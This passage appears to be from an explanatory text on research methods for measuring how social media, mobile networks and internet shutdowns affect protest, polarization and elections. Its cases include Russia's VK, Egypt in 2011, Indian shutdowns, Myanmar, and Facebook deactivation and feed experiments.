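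There are reasons to doubt that the problem was only technical. Nearly identical controls normally make estimates less precise, but the first stage's standard error fell from 0.052 to 0.040. The regression also estimated the effects of both distances precisely and explained more of the variation in VK use than the published version had. Together, the two distances show how much closer a city is to St. Petersburg than to Moscow. If that difference affected both how many students a city sent and how many VK users it had, the correct distances controlled for a real confounder. Adding noise to one distance or dropping it would then bring the confounding back, so the old result would return whether or not the researchers' explanation is right. Driving distances to the two cities are also highly correlated, as the researchers acknowledge, yet using them caused no collapse.

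With the correct straight-line distances, the home towns of Durov's fellow students predicted protest about as strongly as before but barely predicted VK use. If the students affected protest only through VK, both links should have weakened. The mismatch may be due to chance, because the first-stage estimate of 0.029 is imprecise and the true figure could be as high as 0.1.

Cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests in 2011, and that link survived the correction. The estimate of how much of it ran through VK depends on how the regression treats geography, and the researchers chose driving distances only after they had found the error. The evidence still favors a positive effect, but its size is much less certain than "4.6 percentage points" suggests. The argument for coordination is also somewhat weaker, because with driving distances VK's estimated effect on United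 Russia's 2011 vote fell by about a quarter and its confidence interval came very close to zero.

Hager and Krakowski (2024) found similar sensitivity when they corrected their own study of protest and sabotage under secret police surveillance in communist Poland. They had entered the controls in only one of the two stages of the calculation. When they entered them in both, the effect on sabotage became stronger and the effect on protest was no longer statistically significant.

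### Mobile phones, 3G and lightning

The Russian study compares cities at one moment, but studies of mobile networks can follow the same places for years as coverage arrives. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) mapped mobile phone signal across all of Africa from 1998 to 2012 and matched it to the location of protests and to surveys that asked people whether they had taken part in one. One of their sources was GDELT, a database of events compiled from news reports. Mobile phones may also make that database more complete.

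"Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa" found that mobile phones increased protest only during economic downturns. The paper's explanation is that a downturn gives people more to be angry about, and people without work lose no wages by marching. A phone then helps them find out whether others are going. An average over good and bad years would hide this difference. If coverage added four protests a year in a region during recessions and none otherwise, and one year in four was a recession, the average effect would be one extra protest a year, which is too low for recessions and too high for other years.

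Phone companies tend to cover rich and crowded places first, so *Liberation Technology* also uses lightning as an instrument for coverage. Lightning damages masts, which makes coverage slower and more expensive to extend, so places with frequent lightning gained signal later for reasons that had little to do with politics. In the paper's 2016 version, the effects were, if anything, larger with this instrument than without it, as in the VK study. Signal coverage measures who could use a phone rather than who did, so an estimate based on it resembles an intent-to-treat effect, which is usually smaller than the effect on the people who take up the technology.

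*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. 3G was the first generation of mobile networks that made it practical to browse the web and watch videos on a phone. As 3G reached a region, approval of the government fell on average. It fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored newspapers and television. People with 3G also reacted more strongly to real scandals. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies, they became more likely than people without 3G to see their government as corrupt. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes as 3G spread, and populist opposition parties gained votes.

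This finding seems to contradict the one from Russia, where VK raised support for the government, but the technologies and the baselines differ. VK before December 2011 was one network, full of jokes and mostly neutral posts, whereas 3G gave people mobile access to the whole internet, including news that censored television left out. Many Russians without VK in 2011 still had internet access, while many people without 3G had no convenient way to get online. The 3G result is evidence of persuasion because it measures what people think of their government. The African result concerns participation and fits mobilization better, since it appears when people already have a grievance.

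### When the accident works through another route

Lightning, like a cable that brings news sites and email along with a social network, may affect more than the technology being studied. It can damage power lines as well as phone masts, and stormy regions have different weather and harvests, which can also affect unrest. Researchers reduce the problem by comparing how stormy and calm regions change over time, which removes permanent differences between them. The comparison still fails if stormy regions were developing differently for other reasons, for example because unreliable electricity slowed their economies.

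Lightning also affects several technologies at once. The 3G study used it as an instrument too, and storms that delay a basic phone signal can also delay mobile internet. A study that attributes the whole effect to one technology may therefore include effects of another. In Russia, the worry would be that Durov's fellow students brought home political ideas or contacts as well as VK accounts. Comparing them with older and younger age groups helps, because people who studied at the same university in other years should have brought home similar ideas but would not have been among VK's first users.

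A weak first stage makes the bias from any such direct effect worse, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges it. Suppose the students had a direct effect on protest of 0.01, apart from any effect through VK. With the published first stage of 0.132, this would add 0.01 / 0.132, or about 0.08, to the estimated effect of VK. With a first stage of 0.029, it would add about 0.35, nearly as much as the researchers' preferred estimate of the effect itself.

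No test can prove that an instrument affects the outcome only through the technology. Placebo tests can reveal some other routes, and researchers can measure others directly, for instance by checking whether lightning also predicts income.

### When places adopt at different times

Difference-in-differences is simple when one region gets mobile internet and its neighbor never does, but in a real rollout almost every region eventually gets it, at different times. Researchers long handled this with a standard regression that adjusts for permanent differences between places and for events that affect every place in the same year. Its estimates can be badly wrong if the technology's effect grows over time.

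Suppose two regions would each have three protests a year without mobile internet, and that mobile internet adds two protests in its first year in a region and six in its second. The early region gets mobile internet in year 2 and the late region gets it in year 3.

| Protests | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Late region | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Between years 1 and 2, protests rise by two in the early region and stay level in the late one, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of two. Between years 2 and 3, the late region gets connected and its protests rise by two, but protests in the early region rise by four because the effect there is still growing. Using the early region as the comparison group therefore makes it look as if mobile internet prevented two protests. The standard regression averages the two comparisons and gives an effect of zero,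 although mobile internet raised protests by an average of 3.3 a year in the places that had it.

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the standard regression estimate is a weighted average of all such comparisons, including those between newly connected places and places that already have the technology. Newer methods compare newly connected places only with places that are still waiting. This removes the error, but it doesn't help once every place is connected. In the example, everyone has mobile internet in year 3, so the data cannot show what that year would have looked like without it. The shorter the wait between the first and last places, the less a researcher can learn about slow effects, which is a serious limit for AI tools that reach whole countries within days.

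### Effects that hold only in some places and periods

Even a sound estimate may not hold in other places or years. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023) compares internet use with the number of anti-government protests in 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. Up to 2010, protests became more frequent in non-democracies as more people went online, but not in established democracies. After 2010, growth in internet use was not linked to the number of protests in either group, although growth in mobile subscriptions was still linked to slightly more protest in autocracies. Its explanation is that authoritarian governments learned to censor and monitor the internet. The analysis adjusts for differences between countries but does not use chance differences in access to the technology, so other changes in those decades could account for part of the pattern.

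Earlier comparisons across countries have produced conflicting results. Ruijgrok studied more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that wider internet use increased protest in autocracies. Weidmann and Rød studied 1,564 cities in 61 countries from 2005 to 2012 and found that cities in autocracies had fewer protests when they had more internet traffic. The two studies used different measures as well as different samples. Ruijgrok counted people who use the internet, while Weidmann and Rød counted internet addresses in each city.

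An average effect of zero across democracies can also hide large effects in particular episodes. In *Social Media vs. Democracy*, Müller, Schwarz and Shen (2026) compared parts of the United States where Twitter use differed for reasons they consider close to accidental. Higher use predicted participation in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, donations to anti-democratic causes, and belief that the 2020 election was fraudulent.

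The Russian estimate also applies to a narrow set of conditions. VK's effect came mostly from cities with higher incomes and more trust between people, and it appeared only once a substantial share of residents had joined. The 2011 protests surprised the government, which had made no serious attempt to control online content. When the security service asked Durov to block opposition groups during the protests, he refused. Enikolopov and colleagues warn that governments expecting protest can act against online organizing in advance. Russia's censorship of social media grew largely out of the 2011 protests.

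## Using shutdowns, outages and slowdowns

Governments that fear online organizing often go beyond censorship and cut off internet access. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, counts 1,118 internet shutdowns in 77 countries since 2016. Researchers can use shutdowns to study what happens when a technology is taken away. If mobile internet brings people onto the streets, switching it off should keep some of them at home, and the drop in protest should show how much the technology was adding.

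Shutdowns look like good experiments because they are sudden. Internet access usually grows over years, along with incomes, cities and much else, whereas a shutdown has a known start and end and approximate borders. For this reason, Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) argue in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* that researchers can attribute consistent changes after a cut mainly to the cut itself. They tracked daily protests in African countries that cut access between 2017 and mid-2019 and found no consistent drop. Protests often continued at the same pace or accelerated.

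Other researchers have found conflicting results. In *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, Ruohonen (2021) compared countries and found fewer protests where governments shut down the internet. A shutdown seems to have reduced protest in Myanmar, but shutdowns seem to have increased riots in India. People in different countries probably react differently, but some of the disagreement comes from comparing shutdowns with the wrong alternative.

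### Egypt on January 28, 2011

Just after midnight on January 28, 2011, three days after mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began, Egypt's government disconnected nearly every internet provider in the country, sparing one that served the stock exchange. Mobile phones stopped working in most areas that morning. The crowds still grew. *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013) reports 20,000 to 50,000 people in Cairo's Tahrir Square on January 25 and more than 200,000 in the center of the city on January 28. Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

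The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the cut itself enlarged the protests. In his account, it angered people who had stayed out of politics, forced people to talk face to face, and scattered the protest. Instead of a single gathering in Tahrir Square, he counted eight in different parts of Cairo, too many for the police to control.

In Hassanpour's model of how protest spreads, each person has a threshold, the share of their contacts who must be protesting before they join. A few people have a threshold of zero and start the protest. Suppose Mona will march if a quarter of the people she hears from are marching. Online she hears from 100 people, 5 of whom are marching, so she stays home. When the network goes down, she hears only from her eight neighbors, two of whom are marching. That is a quarter, so she goes, and her neighbors now see one more marcher. Protest can spread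 from street to street this way. Keating's *How censorship can backfire* quotes Hassanpour's description of people in a blackout as "influenced by their peers including their radical neighbors in their local networks".

By the same arithmetic, cutting the network can also reduce protest. If 30 of Mona's 100 online contacts are marching and none of her neighbors are, she marches when the network is up and stays home when it is down. In the model, a cut may therefore enlarge or shrink a protest, depending on where the activists live.

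Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists later in 2011 and heard several stories that fit Hassanpour's account. One activist's cousin had mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook, then joined the protests when the government cut communications. Others went out to look for siblings they could not phone, or to see for themselves what was happening. Gerbaudo concludes that the cut gave the protests more energy.

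That conclusion depends on what would have happened without the cut, and the evidence for it is thin. The size of the crowd on January 25 is a poor guide to how many people would have come on January 28. By then protesters had been on the streets for three days and had prepared for a big day, which the Muslim Brotherhood, a large Islamist movement, had come to support. January 28 was also a Friday, when midday prayers bring many Egyptians together. Some activists had foreseen a cut and collected email addresses or posted meeting points well in advance. Without the blackout, the crowd might have been 100,000 or 400,000.

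Gerbaudo also found his interviewees through one another, and nearly all of them were activists, so the sample is likely to miss people who stayed home because they couldn't find out where to go. One interviewee, a student, thought that working phones would have made no difference. The main limitation is that Egypt is a single case, with no city similar to Cairo that stayed connected and could serve as a comparison.

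### Governments cut access when they expect trouble

Egypt's government cut communications because of the protests, as governments often do. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report on shutdowns in 2025 by the digital rights organization Access Now, lists conflict and protest as the dominant triggers of recent years. Economists call this endogenous timing, meaning that the outcome, or the expectation of it, influences when the treatment happens.

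Endogenous timing, where a government cuts the internet in response to unrest, can make an ineffective shutdown look helpful or harmful. Suppose a district normally has one riot a day, and a wave of unrest brings 2, 6, 10, 6 and 2 riots on five successive days. At the end of the third day the government cuts the internet, which has no effect. Comparing the two days after the cut with the three days before it would show riots falling from an average of six a day to four. Comparing the same two days with an ordinary day would suggest that the shutdown quadrupled the number of riots.

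The timing of shutdowns can also follow the government's own plans. Rydzak and colleagues cite research by Anita Gohdes, who found that violence in Syria's civil war surged during network disruptions. An army that is about to attack has reason to cut communications first, so the disruptions may not have caused the surge. Governments may also have political reasons for choosing where to impose shutdowns. Miner finds that the pattern of shutdowns in India fits a strategy of targeting political opponents. Opposition areas may differ from others in how often they protest, even without shutdowns.

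India's state governments have ordered about half of the world's known shutdowns, so researchers have studied the country closely. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, found that violent collective action increased much more than peaceful action during Indian shutdowns. Rydzak argues that people switch from peaceful tactics, such as marches that need an agreed time and route, to violent ones that need less coordination.

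Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *Пробка или кран* (A Cork or a Faucet), similarly found that Indian districts had more protests on the day after a shutdown. They warn that they had no data on attendance, so shutdowns may have produced more gatherings but fewer protesters. For example, eight gatherings of 500 people count as more protests than one march of 10,000. Neither study could observe how the same unrest would have developed with the internet on.

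### Indian subdistricts that stayed online by accident

*Disconnecting Dissent* (Schiller, 2024), a preliminary paper, uses phone signals that cross district boundaries to make a better comparison. Indian officials order shutdowns by district and switch off the masts there, but some rural masts have a range of more than 20 kilometers, so parts of a shut-down district stayed online through masts next door. Schiller treated a subdistrict as still connected if outside signals covered at least half of it, and compared it with bordering subdistricts that lost service in the same shutdown. The government had tried to cut off both groups, and both were near the same unrest.

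Schiller counted riots in the week before and the week after each shutdown, in 102 connected and 128 disconnected subdistricts.

| | Change in riots per subdistrict after the order |
|---|---|
| Kept a signal from next door | −0.46 |
| Lost service | −0.21 |
| Estimated effect of losing service | +0.25 |

Riots fell in both groups because officials tend to order shutdowns when unrest is at its height. The drop was smaller by a quarter of a riot per subdistrict where the internet went off, so the shutdowns seem to have kept unrest going. Looking only at the disconnected areas would therefore make the shutdowns appear to have worked. Schiller found no clear effect on peaceful protests, battles between armed groups or state violence, and suspects that shutdowns leave people just as angry but less organized.

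The design deals with endogenous timing better than earlier work, but it has weaknesses. Schiller's sample includes only subdistricts that had a protest or riot close to the time of the shutdown. It therefore leaves out any calm places where a shutdown prevented unrest, which could hide some of the benefit officials hope for. The connected subdistricts also had about 37 percent more people on average, and riots may fall by more in larger places as a wave of unrest subsides. However, the two groups had similar numbers of riots before the shutdowns.

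The estimate is also imprecise. Some subdistricts appear in several shutdowns, and when Schiller allowed for this, the confidence interval widened enough to include zero. Schiller also left out Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns are longest and most complicated to code. This removed 72 percent of the protests and riots recorded around shutdowns, so the result describes only the rest of India, where people have had less practice at organizing offline.

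### Myanmar after the coup

In February 2021 Myanmar's military seized power, and Facebook, the country's main social network, became a center of resistance. Six weeks later the regime blocked mobile data nationwide. Because the block covered every region, Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control*, compared townships by how many people stood to lose a reliable connection. He estimated this by mapping mobile signal, then combined the estimates with 17 million Facebook posts and with records of protests and violence from ACLED, a database of political conflict.

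Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half after the cut, and protests fell by about 25 percent. That 25 percent is a before-and-after comparison, so it also includes the effects of arrests, fear and fatigue. Comparing townships is more informative. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, protests fell by a further 8 to 9 percent. Protests would therefore fall by roughly a quarter more in a township with 50,000 connected people than in one with 20,000.

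Connected townships tend to be urban, so if soldiers began to crack down harder in cities in the same weeks, Fertig's difference-in-differences estimate of the shutdown's effect would include some of the crackdown's effect.

Fertig found no effect on violence in Myanmar, but his measure covers events such as armed clashes and attacks on civilians, while the increase in India was in riots. Schiller also found no effect on battles or state violence in India, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The studies differ more on peaceful protest, which fell in Myanmar and showed no clear change in India, though Schiller's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

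Later shutdowns in Myanmar had no significant effect on protest, although Facebook activity still fell more in well-connected places. By then the military was arresting people for their posts, and its supporters were flooding Facebook with propaganda and threats. A smaller share of posts was political, and a larger share of the political posts used pro-military language. Fertig concludes that a network under surveillance no longer helped protesters, so cutting it did them little harm. Protesters may also have learned to organize without it. Studying only the later shutdowns would have led a researcher to conclude that the internet did not matter for protest in Myanmar.

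### What a cut takes away and what it adds

Even with a perfect comparison group, the effect of a shutdown is rarely the reverse of the effect of social media. One reason is that a shutdown removes many things at once, which researchers call a bundled treatment. Egypt's government cut phone calls along with the internet. Schiller points out that people in India need an internet connection to claim food subsidies and guaranteed public work. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023), which estimates the economic cost of Indian shutdowns, describes an order that covered only mobile service but amounted to a near-complete internet blackout. People who cannot get paid may protest for that reason, or may be too busy finding food to protest.

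A shutdown can also coincide with a much larger event. Iran's government cut access during unrest in January 2026, and the country went offline again on February 28, as the United States and Israel began military operations. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) gives several estimates of the share of normal connectivity that remained, from about 4 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Comparing Iranian protests before and after February 28 could not separate the effect of the blackout from that of the war.

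A ban may itself provoke protest. On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. On September 8, young people angry about corruption and the ban marched on parliament in Kathmandu. At least 19 people died in the police response. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

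Suppose that platforms bring 5,000 people to a protest, and that blocking the platforms makes 8,000 others angry enough to come. The block then raises attendance by 3,000. This increase combines the loss of the people the platforms brought with the gain from anger at the block, and the total alone cannot separate the two. Treating it as the effect of the technology alone would lead to the false conclusion that the platforms had been keeping people at home.

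Shutdowns do not always provoke a backlash. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the protest descriptions in Schiller's data mention the shutdown, although anger about it could have brought people out for other causes. *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, by Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis, describes growing public support for shutdowns in India. A ban on popular platforms in a country that has rarely had one, like Nepal's, is probably more provocative than the latest of many local shutdowns.

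Governments have continued to restrict social media during unrest since Nepal did. Gabon suspended it on February 17, 2026, while teachers and civil servants were on strike, and kept the ban for eight months. Many users got around it with VPNs, services that hide which sites a person visits, according to Российская газета's *В Габоне отменили запрет на социальные сети, введенный 8 месяцев назад* (2026). During French school protests in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron sought to restrict social media, which *Unmasked Agendas* (Kampmark, 2026) criticizes as an attempt to silence dissent. *For Youth, Losing Access to Social Media Means Losing Access to Power* (Vartanian and Bhatia, 2026) opposes such limits because young activists around the world use social media to mobilize. Both this argument and the case for restrictions assume that the platforms add a lot to protest, and a ban imposed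 at the height of a protest wave would be a poor test of that assumption.

Studies of shutdowns compare the technology with whatever substitutes people can improvise that week, such as the VPNs in Gabon, word of mouth and platforms that the order missed. In Nepal, TikTok stayed open because it had registered, and protesters used it. If these substitutes work well, a small effect shows that people could replace the network at short notice, not that it had been unimportant.

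A movement that loses its network keeps the contacts it made there, as does someone who gives up a social network for a week. One Egyptian organizer told Gerbaudo that mobilization had been 80 percent Facebook and 20 percent face to face before January 25, and the reverse afterwards. Much of Facebook's contribution had therefore already been made by January 28. Suppose a network recruits 4,000 people to a movement that would otherwise have 1,000 members, and all 5,000 agree to meet every Friday in the main square. If the government then cuts the network and 4,500 people still come, the cut has reduced the crowd by 500, although the network had added 4,000.

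A shutdown can also make the network look more important than it was if organizers have stopped maintaining phone trees and printing leaflets. That bias should shrink in a long shutdown, as people rebuild these older methods.

### Interruptions nobody ordered

Technical failures avoid some of these problems because they are not responses to unrest and are unlikely to provoke protests themselves. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, used such failures to study attacks on refugees in Germany, which took in around a million refugees in 2015 and 2016. They combined data on 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson and assault, with data on activity on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party.

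In weeks when the page had more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in towns where more people used it. Between a week with few such posts and a week with many, the extra rise in a town with one standard deviation more users was about 35 percent of the average attack rate. But towns with more users might simply have had more people who were hostile to refugees and reacted to the same news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when the connection failed.

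Eight major Facebook outages affected the whole country while the rest of the internet kept working. Attacks fell during these outages, particularly in towns with many users of the AfD page. Müller and Schwarz also identified 313 severe local internet outages, each in one municipality in one week. During these, the rate of attacks was 70 percent lower than average, and the link between refugee posts and attacks disappeared. To check whether this was due to chance, they randomly drew 500 sets of 313 imaginary outages. The result was weaker than the real one in 97 percent of the sets.

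The 70 percent figure rests on very few events. Germany had 3,335 incidents in 495,726 municipality-weeks (one municipality observed for one week), or about one in every 149. At that rate, 313 municipality-weeks would contain only about two incidents. A broader measure covering more than 1,200 municipality-weeks gave similar results, but at the same rate those would contain only about eight.

A local internet outage, like a shutdown, cuts off more than social media. The link between posts and attacks disappeared in towns with little Facebook use as well as in those with a lot, so losing the rest of the internet may have mattered too. Müller and Schwarz reply that general internet use made no difference once they had accounted for social media. The Facebook outages isolate the platform's effect better, but there were only eight. Together, the two kinds of outage are reasonable evidence that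 social media helped spread the violence, but weak evidence of how much it contributed.

Other researchers have used slowdowns, which are more common than complete failures. *The Effect of Internet on Political Mobilization* (Ackermann, Angus and colleagues, 2018, preliminary draft) measures latency, the time a small signal takes to reach a device and return. Worldwide latency depends heavily on accidents, such as ship anchors and fishing boats cutting undersea cables, or the earthquake off Taiwan in December 2006 that slowed connections across the region. Even the online audience for the British royal wedding in 2011 had no visible effect on speed, so a local protest is very unlikely to slow the world's internet.

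Ackermann and colleagues compared weekly protests in 18,907 districts around the world from 2006 to 2012. Districts with more internet activity were more likely to have a protest in weeks when the global internet was fast. Their estimates imply that when global speed improved by one standard deviation, the weekly chance of a protest rose by about 0.2 percentage points more in a district with one standard deviation more internet activity. The average weekly chance was 2.3 percent. The effect appeared for demonstrations, but not clearly for strikes or violent protests. The researchers suggest this is because strikes need longer planning and violence usually starts on the spot.

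One of the study's own checks casts doubt on its result. Next week's internet speed cannot cause this week's protest, yet when used alone it predicted protest about as strongly as this week's speed did. This may be only because speed changes slowly, so the two figures are similar. When both were included, next week's speed was no longer significant, but the estimate for this week's speed also became much less certain. Anything else that changes gradually within a year could produce the same pattern. The amount of online news is one possibility, because the study took its protest data from GDELT's news reports.

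Angelini, Bertinelli and colleagues also relied on broken cables, using lightning and undersea earthquakes as instruments to study the Arab Spring in Jordan, Lebanon and the Palestinian Territories. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in access to the news channels Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya made people about 6.5 percent more likely to protest. A broken cable interrupts messaging and Facebook as well as news, so their effects can't be separated using the earthquakes alone.

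Unlike planned shutdowns, most accidental outages are short and happen in ordinary weeks, when few people are thinking of protesting, so researchers can learn little from them about losing the network during an uprising. Shutdowns for school exams fall somewhere in between. Several Indian states have cut the internet to stop cheating, and the exam calendar sets the dates in advance, so unrest rarely determines the timing. Researchers could use these shutdowns to measure effects in calm periods, as long as the exams themselves do not cause protests.

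### How to judge a shutdown study

These questions help to judge how much a shutdown study shows:

- Who chose the time and place, and why? A technical fault or an exam timetable is better evidence than an order issued during a riot.
- Which places faced the same unrest but kept their connection? If there are none, look for places that had less to lose, and check that protest was following the same path in both groups before the cut.
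- How much did use actually fall? The wording of an order is a poor guide, because a mobile cut may take down nearly everything or leave a signal from next door. Traffic data or counts of posts are better.
- What else stopped working, and what else began that day? Look for lost phone calls, payments and public services, and for curfews, arrests or fighting.
- Did people protest against the cut itself? If so, the change in protest combines the lost tool with the new grievance.
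- What could people use instead, and how long did they have to adapt? Compare the first days with later weeks, and a first shutdown with a tenth.
- What did the researchers count? More events can mean fewer people, and riots, armed clashes and peaceful marches may respond differently. A blackout can also keep events out of the records.
- How many events does the estimate depend on? A large percentage change in a rare outcome may come down to two or three incidents.
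- Does the conclusion match the comparison? A study of a sudden cut can estimate what a similar cut would do in a similar place. A claim about a world in which the technology never existed needs other evidence, such as its uneven spread.

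## Randomizing access for individuals

Shutdown studies struggle to find a fair comparison because governments choose when and where to shut down the internet. Researchers can avoid that problem by disconnecting consenting individuals at random. In a deactivation experiment, they recruit users of a platform, pay a random group to leave it for some weeks, and survey everyone afterwards. The people who stay show what the leavers would have thought and done if they had not left.

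### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Recruitment advertisements reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,897 completed the first survey and entered the experiment. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They were happier, less informed about the news and less polarized. Issue polarization, the gap between the two parties' supporters on policy questions, fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarization, how much more warmly people feel toward their own side than the other, fell by 0.06, which could have been chance.

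Two of the same economists then ran a much larger version with other academics and researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta funded the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

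A random 27 percent of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. The control group's short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, so the study measures the effect of the five weeks when only the first group was away.

Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used their platform on a typical day. During the five weeks, 15 to 20 percent of the $150 group still did despite the offer, while daily use in the control group returned almost to its old level. The offer cut daily use by about (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90, or 83 percent. Allcott and colleagues used the offer as an instrument to estimate the complier effect, which here is the effect of staying off completely on people whom $150 persuaded to leave.

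| Effect of leaving before the 2020 election | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (not significant) | between −0.028 and 0.050 SD |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (not significant) | −0.030 SD (not significant) |
| Issue polarization | within ±0.04 SD | within ±0.04 SD |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | within ±0.04 SD | within ±0.04 SD |
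| Voter turnout | within about ±1.6 points | within about ±1.6 points |

The only clear effect was on participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving Facebook changed overall knowledge only slightly because it had two opposite effects. People who left knew less about recent events, by 0.098 standard deviations, but were slightly better at spotting false stories, though this improvement was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Leaving Facebook also lowered Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. An effect of that size would matter in a close election, but the estimate fell just short of the researchers' preset significance threshold.

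Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the estimate of 0.031 equals about a year and a half of growth. That would be a lot for five weeks if the effect were real and kept adding up, but it is a small part of the total rise of about 0.9 since 1978. Allcott and colleagues conclude that any effect of Facebook is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

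### Who leaves, and for what

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to join the 2020 experiment, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the sample. The results apply to people who were willing to give up their accounts for $150 in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. An activist who runs a protest group on Facebook is unlikely to accept that offer, but such activists may account for much of the platform's effect on unrest.

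Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Those who left Facebook replaced roughly a quarter of that time with other apps, spending about 2 extra minutes a day on Instagram, 8 on other social apps and 1 on news apps. They could also still use Messenger and WhatsApp, which are useful for organizing. The experiment thus compares using Facebook with using its main substitutes, so it provides little evidence about a world without social media.

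Facebook restored the accounts on November 4, 2020, the day after the election, so the experiment missed most of the false claims of fraud that led up to the attack on the Capitol. A short absence can even give an effect the wrong sign. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to asking long-term smokers to quit for two weeks. Many would become irritable and gain weight, so a trial that short would suggest that smoking is good for people.

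One way around this is to add something to people's media diet instead of taking something away. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for five months, randomly assigning them to mostly political or mostly apolitical creators. This design measures the effect of new exposure and doesn't depend on the effects of past exposure wearing off.

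### Different results in Bosnia and Brazil

Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, ran a deactivation experiment with 556 people in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Leaving Facebook lowered people's reported regard for other ethnic groups, compared with staying on it. According to *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization?*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, the effect was more common among people in ethnically homogeneous areas.

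Displacement may explain this. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one group, a person who leaves Facebook and spends more time with neighbors may lose their only regular contact with other groups. A resident of a mixed town would still meet members of those groups in person. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that the American findings apply elsewhere. Bosnians who left Facebook did become less informed about the news, as Americans had.

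*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested a partial withdrawal in Brazil, where misinformation often spreads through WhatsApp. In the weeks before the 2022 presidential election, participants stopped receiving multimedia on WhatsApp but kept the app. They saw significantly fewer false rumors, but they were no less likely to believe false news and no less polarized, so measuring exposure alone would have made the intervention look successful.

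Political advertising shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, participation or belief in the election's legitimacy. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the ads may have had little opportunity to change minds. The experiment also measured only the effect of removing ads from individual users while the campaigns kept advertising to everyone else and spending the money they raised.

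### A control group on an emergency feed

Another part of Meta's 2020 election project changed what people saw but left their accounts open. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a random group of consenting users got a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the control group kept the standard feed, which an algorithm ranks. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that reduced content from like-minded sources, also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

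Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the research had found "no detectable impact" of Meta's algorithms on polarization or on people's political views. But the experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and the control feed was unusual because Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, known as "break-glass" measures, partly to hold back false claims of voter fraud.

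Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent between election day and early March 2021. The original paper had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that difference.

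A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have inflated the 40.9 percent reduction. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share with the emergency changes was about 59. If the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, without them, which is 22 percent below the chronological feed. If they applied only in the last seven of the 13 weeks, it would have been about 32 percent below. Either way the algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content, but by less than 40.9 percent. These figures are approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. There may also have been a surge of election rumors, in which case the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content by more than 24 percent.

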